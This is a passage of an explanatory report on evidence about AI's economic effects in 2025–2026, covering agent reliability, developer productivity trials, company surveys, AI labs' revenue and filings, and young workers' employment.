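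In an independent study from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 run research projects themselves, using questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two case studies cannot establish a success rate, and newer models are available.

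METR's expenditure horizon also takes cost into account. Even in the NanoGPT contest, where a computer could check every attempt, agents were better value than people only on small budgets. However, a lab can use both agents and people, and far more computing power than METR did.

### Why both findings can be true

METR measured how fast a company improves its models, while Naam measured how long a task can be before agents fail too often. A company can improve its models considerably faster with agents that nobody would let work unsupervised for a day.

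Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher divides eight hours of work into 30 tasks of 16 minutes each. An agent gets 80% of them right. The researcher spends five minutes instructing the agent and checking the result of each task, notices every failure and redoes the failed tasks by hand. The average time per task is then:

5 + 0.2 × 16 = 8.2 minutes

With the agent's help, the researcher finishes the work almost twice as fast. But if the agent did all 30 tasks in a row on its own, with an 80% chance of success on each, and any mistake spoiled the result, its chance of success would be 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. An agent can therefore greatly help a researcher even if it would almost always fail to do the whole job alone.

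The whole company would gain less than this if it cannot hand some of its research to agents, and more if each person supervises several agents at once. The example also assumes that checking is quick and catches every mistake, which is easier to achieve with a program that people can run than with a decision about which experiment to try next.

The type of task also matters. Anthropic's index mostly measures problems with clear answers, so AI research could be raising scores twice as fast while reliability on vague requests improves slowly. The findings also come from different companies, and Anthropic's agents might be more dependable than OpenAI's or Google's. This remains unresolved because, as Naam complains, Anthropic has not released comparable data.

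In the example, more reliable agents would soon bring smaller gains unless they could also handle longer tasks. Even if they never failed, the researcher would still spend five minutes on every 16-minute task, so the work could go at most 3.2 times as fast. With two-hour tasks, an 80% success rate and 15 minutes of instruction and checking, the researcher would spend an average of 39 minutes per task, which is about three times as fast as working alone. If agents never failed at these tasks, the work would go eight times as fast.

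The acceleration METR found is therefore more likely to continue if the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete inside the labs grows along with benchmark results. If it grows as slowly as Naam believes, people will keep spending much of their day giving instructions and checking results, and Anthropic may find its next doubling of pace much harder than the last.

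## Experiments and field studies of people working with AI

Checking and correcting an AI system's work can take longer than doing the work by hand. This seems to have happened to 16 experienced programmers in a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). AI has since improved so much that the slowdown is mostly of historical interest, but the trial is still the clearest evidence of how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

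The developers had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

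Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. On these figures, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would estimate 48 minutes.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the developers used AI on harder tasks. They also defined the tasks in advance, so AI could not make them look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

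However, Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other programmers, and say it is consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. These developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from AI, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

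### Feeling faster

The developers estimated that AI reduced their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% more time, which made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they seem to have misjudged AI's contribution in particular. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting that AI would reduce the time by 39% and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

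Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might make it feel faster, but the evidence for this explanation is unclear. People also use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. For example, a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard with AI may save many hours compared with building it by hand, but might never have built it without AI. In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore tried to measure the value of their work as well as its speed.

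The typical respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they were probably more interested in AI than most. If they overestimated their speed as much as the developers in the trial did, they were actually about twice as fast. Nobody knows whether that correction applies to newer tools, but the developers' overestimate is a good reason to distrust self-reports such as the 12-fold gain claimed by Anthropic's staff.

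### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

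The real gains were probably larger than measured. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR (2026) that they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

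METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends more on the interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured times. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

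### A company that set out to double its output

Studies that use company records do not have to persuade people to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

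He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31.

AI may not account for all of this increase. The preferred estimate is 1.46 times, which comes from comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. This estimate could be too high because developers chose when and how much to use AI, or too low because the method removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, including better models.

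The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. But the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Since the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

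Other companies' records are less reassuring about quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains. He and colleagues used undone changes as their main warning sign, a measure that can miss defects that surface later.

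He and colleagues consider their result an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. By April 2026, the average developer there was using $856 a month of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is about $19 per pull request, which is cheap compared with a programmer's time if the changes are useful.

### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

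*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code reached users. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version that others can use.

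| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not applicable | 1.3 times |

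The often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity refers to commits. It is the sum of separate estimates, including one for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, so it does not compare a single group of developers before and after AI.

The average also gives every developer equal weight, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of users but by only 62% among the most active. Total output therefore probably rose by less than the average.

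People often adopt a new tool when they are about to start a busy period, which could make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other, Docker, was followed by a 23% rise in commits. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise in commits seen with AI tools, but a bias of that size could matter for the much smaller rise in releases.

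Even software that is released may go unused. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed about the same. Total downloads also stayed flat for new Android apps and kept falling for new Chrome extensions.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the additional apps are not reaching users. But 14% of 100,000 new apps is 14,000 with at least ten ratings, compared with at most about 10,500 before, so more new apps may be finding a small audience. This comparison is approximate because the shares and totals come from slightly different months. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use or sell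 to other businesses, where AI might be saving money.

### Consultants and other office workers

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment outside software. It appeared in a journal this year, but the experiment took place in 2023 with GPT-4. The researchers gave 758 consultants realistic consulting tasks and let only some of them use AI. According to *Why AI Makes Some Workers 25% More Productive (And Others Slower)*, a summary by the software vendor Zemith, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On tasks outside AI's strengths, using it could make their answers less accurate.

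Gains across a whole job look much smaller. Fisher (2025) reports on a survey across companies in which AI saved workers 2.8% of their time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. Workers would save that much if they used AI for about 11% of their work and it cut the time for those tasks by a quarter. The survey didn't cover the consultants in the experiment, but the calculation shows how a large gain on some tasks can be a small gain over a working day.

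Companies might gain more from AI by changing how people work together. PYMNTS's *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes research suggesting that one person with AI can match two people without it. An employer that keeps two-person teams may miss much of the benefit. Demirer also recommends smaller teams, and says in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* that current workflows were designed before AI.

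### Lasting bottlenecks or work in transition?

Pragmatists can explain the small rise in releases with the reasoning behind the bottleneck formula, since people still have to review, test and publish what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value this far below 1 means that extra code is of little use unless people also do more of the remaining work.

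However, they estimated it from autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. When they applied the same model to agents working alongside developers, it predicted much smaller increases in files, commits and pull requests than they found. Agents apparently help with some of the later steps too, so the bottleneck can move. The company that He and colleagues studied shifted much of its reviewing to AI within months, but it is too early to say whether this removed the bottleneck or will just cause problems later.

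People who expect superintelligence soon can answer that the studies measured AI too early, before companies had reorganised and before the latest models appeared. In one study, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled after about nine months of use. This suggests that people were learning to use the tools, but the models also improved during those months, and the data cannot separate the two causes.

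Demirer and colleagues found stronger signs that better models increase the gains from using AI. Among the first people to use autocomplete, the gain did not grow over time, but the underlying model also stayed the same. Among the first users of Claude Code, the gain levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

METR has since compared two models directly in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, differences in experience with AI are unlikely to explain the result. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured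 result, and it does not show how either group would have done without AI.

The evidence on writing code therefore gives good support to the believers' explanation, and results from early 2025 are a poor guide to what programmers can do with AI today. The evidence on finished products is closer to what the pragmatists expect. The percentage increase in code was more than three times as large with agents working alongside developers as with autocomplete, but the percentage increase in releases was only twice as large. Releases take time to prepare, so the gap may shrink, but the study followed developers for only 30 weeks after they adopted AI.

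Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to change how they work, so the need to reorganise favours neither side. The two sides disagree about how long this takes. The company with the doubling target needed ten months, whereas factories took decades to adapt to electricity. But it was a software company with an unlimited AI budget, and most of its gain came from code projects started since 2022. In its older projects, AI raised output by only about 12%, which could be due to chance, and much of the software at a typical bank or insurer is probably in older projects too.

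## Company surveys, revenue and spending

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Headlines reported this as a 95% failure rate for corporate AI projects, which the data do not support.

### What the 95% counts

Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The famous figure covers only "task-specific" tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job such as checking contracts.

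| Share of organisations that | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that never looked into a task-specific tool and another 40% that looked into one but never piloted it, so neither group had a project that could fail. One in four organisations that piloted a task-specific tool succeeded, compared with four in five that piloted a chatbot. Challapally and colleagues give the chatbot results little credit because chatbots mainly help individuals and do not visibly raise profit.

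A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool with a modest benefit would fail this test. But the test also relies on people's impressions, which misled the programmers in METR's first trial.

If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it means two or three of them. Even if the sample had been random, which it was not, the true share could be anywhere between about 1% and 16%. Challapally and colleagues call their figures only "directionally accurate" and say that organisations may define success differently. The only reviewer they name is also one of the report's authors.

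The timing probably lowered the success rate too. Large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, while the research lasted six months. A pilot that a large company started in January 2025 could have been going well in June and still counted as a failure.

Challapally and colleagues mainly blame a "learning gap", meaning that most tools did not retain feedback, adapt to their users or fit into existing work. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT. She would not use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it did not retain clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

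The report plays down model quality as a cause, although its respondents rated poor output the second most common obstacle, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. If the report's diagnosis is right, better products should solve part of the problem. Anthropic has since given Claude a memory and reusable instructions for recurring work. Fitting a tool into a company's routines takes longer, a point on which the report agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor.

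### Five per cent, 22% or 90%

Newer surveys give higher figures, partly because their criteria are easier to meet. *The state of AI in 2026*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

That combination fits the pragmatists' view, since wider use of agents has not increased the number of companies reporting an effect on profits. But a yes-or-no question misses some progress, because a company whose gain grew from 1% to 10% of profit would give the same answer both years. If all the firms in an industry cut costs at once, competition may also force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

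Cost savings have disappointed many buyers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive". But an 8% saving could be worthwhile, depending on what the AI cost and which expenses it reduced.

The US Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes, most of them small. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. Adoption could be faster, because technologies often spread more quickly once they become familiar, but these figures show no sign of the sudden change that the believers expect.

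Measured AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, which leaves out a plumber who uses a chatbot to write advertisements. It now asks about any business function, so comparing old answers with new ones would exaggerate the growth. The rise from 18% to 22% was measured with the same question throughout.

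Survey results also depend on who is asked. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells automation software. The poll found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut down tomorrow, more than twice the share of American firms that use AI at all.

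| Question | Who answered | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Has a task-specific tool had a marked, lasting effect? | Organisations in the NANDA report, 2025 | 5% |
| Does the firm use AI? | US firms of all sizes, July 2026 | 22% |
| Has AI had any effect on operating profit? | Companies in McKinsey's survey, 2026 | 37% |
| Is the company scaling up agents? | Companies with revenue above $1 billion, 2026 | 40% |
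| Has the company bought an official AI subscription? | Companies in the NANDA report, 2025 | 40% |
| Would it stop functioning properly without its AI supplier? | US executives polled by Zapier, 2026 | 47% |
| Do any staff regularly use personal AI tools for work? | Companies in the NANDA report, 2025 | over 90% |

The share of firms that use AI is also a poor measure of how many people work with it. For example, an economy might have ten firms with 500 employees each and 90 firms with five. If all the large firms and 12 of the small ones used AI, only 22% of firms would use it, but those firms would employ 93% of the workers.

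### What the labs earn

The labs' revenue is much better evidence for the believers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game.

The labs usually announce a run rate, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A run rate of $65 billion means about $5.4 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. When a company grows quickly, its run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Its revenue for the whole year was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

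Stock-market filings report actual revenue, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in them. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* added results up to the end of September. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from investor presentations and unnamed people who know their contents.

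| Revenue in 2026 | Anthropic, from its filings | OpenAI, from press reports | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's latest figures. OpenAI's come from two reports. *业绩暴雷后紧急“灭火”，OpenAI CFO全员会表态* (龙) is a Chinese report on what the company told investors, and *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) relies on one unnamed person.

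AI revenue is on pace to exceed what some believers in imminent superintelligence predicted. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as the $35 billion that *AI 2027* predicted the leading lab would earn in the whole year.

The growth rate supports their case less. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading labs, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. He asked whether growth would rise towards Anthropic's usual tenfold or fall towards OpenAI's three- to fourfold once Anthropic had no more customers to win from its rival. In the third quarter, the two companies' combined revenue rose by 48%, which would be 4.8-fold over a year. That is very fast, but about the same rate as in 2025.

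Growth seems to have slowed again since then. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, a pace of about 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook, according to unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The article attributes this to the lacklustre launch of GPT-6.2. Two months is too short to show a lasting change.

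Unnamed sources can also be badly wrong. In September Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. That would mean revenue of about $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August combined. OpenAI would have had to earn less per month in July and August than it did in the spring, and then nearly triple its sales. The later figure of $50 billion fits the quarterly revenue much better.

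Anthropic's accounting also complicates comparisons between the two labs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the fee as a cost. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), this makes it look bigger than companies that count only what they receive. Fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in that half-year, so leaving them out would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about a sixth, which would still put it ahead of OpenAI.

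### A few thousand companies pay most of the bill

Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about 13 times that of the previous 12 months. The number of American firms using AI rose by less than 25% in eight months. Both can be true because surveys measure how many firms use AI, while revenue also depends on how much each firm spends.

According to Sacra's analysis of the filing, about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue over those 12 months. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, so even if all the large customers were American, they would make up only 0.2% of those firms.

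A survey of whether firms use AI counts each user equally, however much it spends. He and colleagues studied a software company with about 800 developers. At $856 a month for each developer, Claude Code would cost the company $8.2 million a year, about 34,000 times the $240 that a bakery would pay for a single $20-a-month Claude subscription.

Anthropic's existing customers also spend far more than they did a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who left.

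Many of these heavy users are large companies. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in those 12 months. For a company with billions in revenue, $100,000 may pay for little more than a pilot, so the figure doesn't show that these firms have reorganised their work around AI.

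Much of the revenue probably comes from programming. In February 2026, Futurum Group put Claude Code's share of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate at more than $2.5 billion, or about 18%. That excludes revenue from programmers who use Claude through other companies' products. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guess they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If the guess is right, adding their shares to Claude Code's gives about 42%, although the figures cover different periods.

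Dependence on the largest customers has since fallen. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together accounted for about a quarter. This wider range of customers may still use AI mostly for coding, since banks and retailers employ programmers too. If so, the revenue is good evidence that AI is useful in programming, where people can easily test the results, but much weaker evidence that it is useful in claims handling or law.

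### Does spending show value?

When a company pays for AI month after month, somebody there presumably thinks it is worth the money. Usage charges make up 79% of Anthropic's revenue, and 程 writes that many of its large customers have no long-term contract. They could have cut their spending at any time but increased it ninefold, which is hard to explain as a passing experiment.

Buyers can still misjudge how much AI helps them. A head of procurement at a drug company asked Challapally and colleagues how she could measure the benefit of a tool that helps her team work faster. If staff overestimate how much time AI saves them, they will ask their employer to renew it. Companies such as Cursor buy AI to resell it, so their spending is evidence of value only if their own customers keep paying.

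High revenue would mean little if the labs sold AI far below cost, but Anthropic seems close to covering its costs, including research. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, well ahead of its 2028 break-even target. In the third quarter it lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Nolan reports that the company blamed expensive short-term computing power, and that the quarter's costs included about $2 billion to match employees' donations. Anthropic's widely reported net loss of $104 billion over nine months came mostly from accounting charges that grew as the company became more valuable.

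OpenAI's finances are much weaker. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. In 2025 it spent about $2.60, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and capefearadvisors cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors are still paying for much of the service that OpenAI's customers and many free users receive.

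Price cuts could still reverse some of these gains, as Kharazian expects. Anthropic says lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so the price cuts and discounts explain only a small part of the slowdown.

Spending on data centres is much weaker evidence of value, because companies build them for customers they hope to have later. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026, which was up 77% from $410 billion. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Spread over five years, $725 billion is $145 billion a year before electricity and staff, compared with the $108 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together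 would earn at their third-quarter rate of $27 billion a quarter. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services.

Some of this money also returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. The payments from Anthropic's other customers are still real, but an investor who adds up the announcements may count the same dollars twice. A fall in demand would also hurt both Anthropic and Amazon, which is its supplier as well as its shareholder.

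Anthropic's commitments, almost all for computing, come to $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, the company would earn $67.8 billion in a year, and it has only $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract. But it held $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised $81.3 billion more when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

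The payments rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In the third quarter, computing costs were 58% of Anthropic's revenue. To keep that ratio with the later payments, the company would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. It would reach that in about eight months if revenue grew fivefold a year, the low end of what the AI Futures Project assumes, and in about 16 months at the slower pace that Sacra's estimates imply. Anthropic's suppliers are therefore counting on AI to become a very large business, which a pragmatist could also expect, but they can be paid in full without superintelligence.

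## Jobs, productivity and interest rates

Revenue shows how much companies pay for AI, but not whether they need fewer people or get more done. National statistics measure both. If AI pushed unemployment to 10–20%, as Amodei warned it might, the monthly figures would show it almost at once. A smaller effect, or one limited to a small group, could continue for years before it noticeably changed the national totals. Researchers have therefore concentrated on people in their early twenties, because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anybody.

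### A 19% gap among the youngest workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Software development ranks high and construction low.

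Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

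The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening. There is no comparable gap among older workers. Firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, while young people are leaving those jobs at a lower rate. The hardest pattern to explain without AI is that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them, and does not appear where they mostly use it to help them do the task themselves.

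Still, these changes are barely visible in total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, that would amount to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the period, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses.

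### What else changed in 2022?

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, the year ChatGPT arrived. Technology companies were also recovering from a hiring boom, and many offices had recently switched to remote or hybrid work. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that attributing changes in the job market to AI is flawed, and they raise higher interest rates as one alternative explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations by adjusting for how strongly each one affects an occupation. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups at firms with records going back to 2018.

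| Adjusting for | Difference in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, but the measure used comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Adjusting for education halves the estimate. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point gain.

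The smaller figures are not necessarily the better ones. AI may be good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But the pandemic disrupted these young people's education, and employers may be reacting to that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, roughly 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a range and say that neither measures a causal effect.

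Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to its earlier level by November 2022. The other 17 came after that, so a simple return to normal doesn't explain them.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how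 it weights the survey. The finding therefore looks solid for white-collar industries but doubtful for the economy as a whole.

### The case for blaming remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the most detailed case for another cause, remote work. Beginners are easier to teach and supervise in person, so remote work makes them less attractive to hire. Remote work also affects largely the same occupations as AI. When Lambert and Schindler rank occupations by exposure to each, the correlation between the rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

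The study uses 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When the effects of AI and remote work are estimated separately, each predicts that the junior share of new hires falls by around five percentage points more in a highly exposed occupation than in a much less exposed one. When they are estimated together, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks sharply, often to a level that could be due to chance. For example, relative to construction carpenters, about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts has shifted from a junior to a senior person.

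When two causes overlap this much, a statistical model may attribute the effect to whichever one is measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also found that firms and regions that actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer junior workers.

The timing supports their case, because the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, as the economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, also finds that youth unemployment started rising before AI spread widely, and concludes that remote work has contributed meaningfully to young graduates' difficulties.

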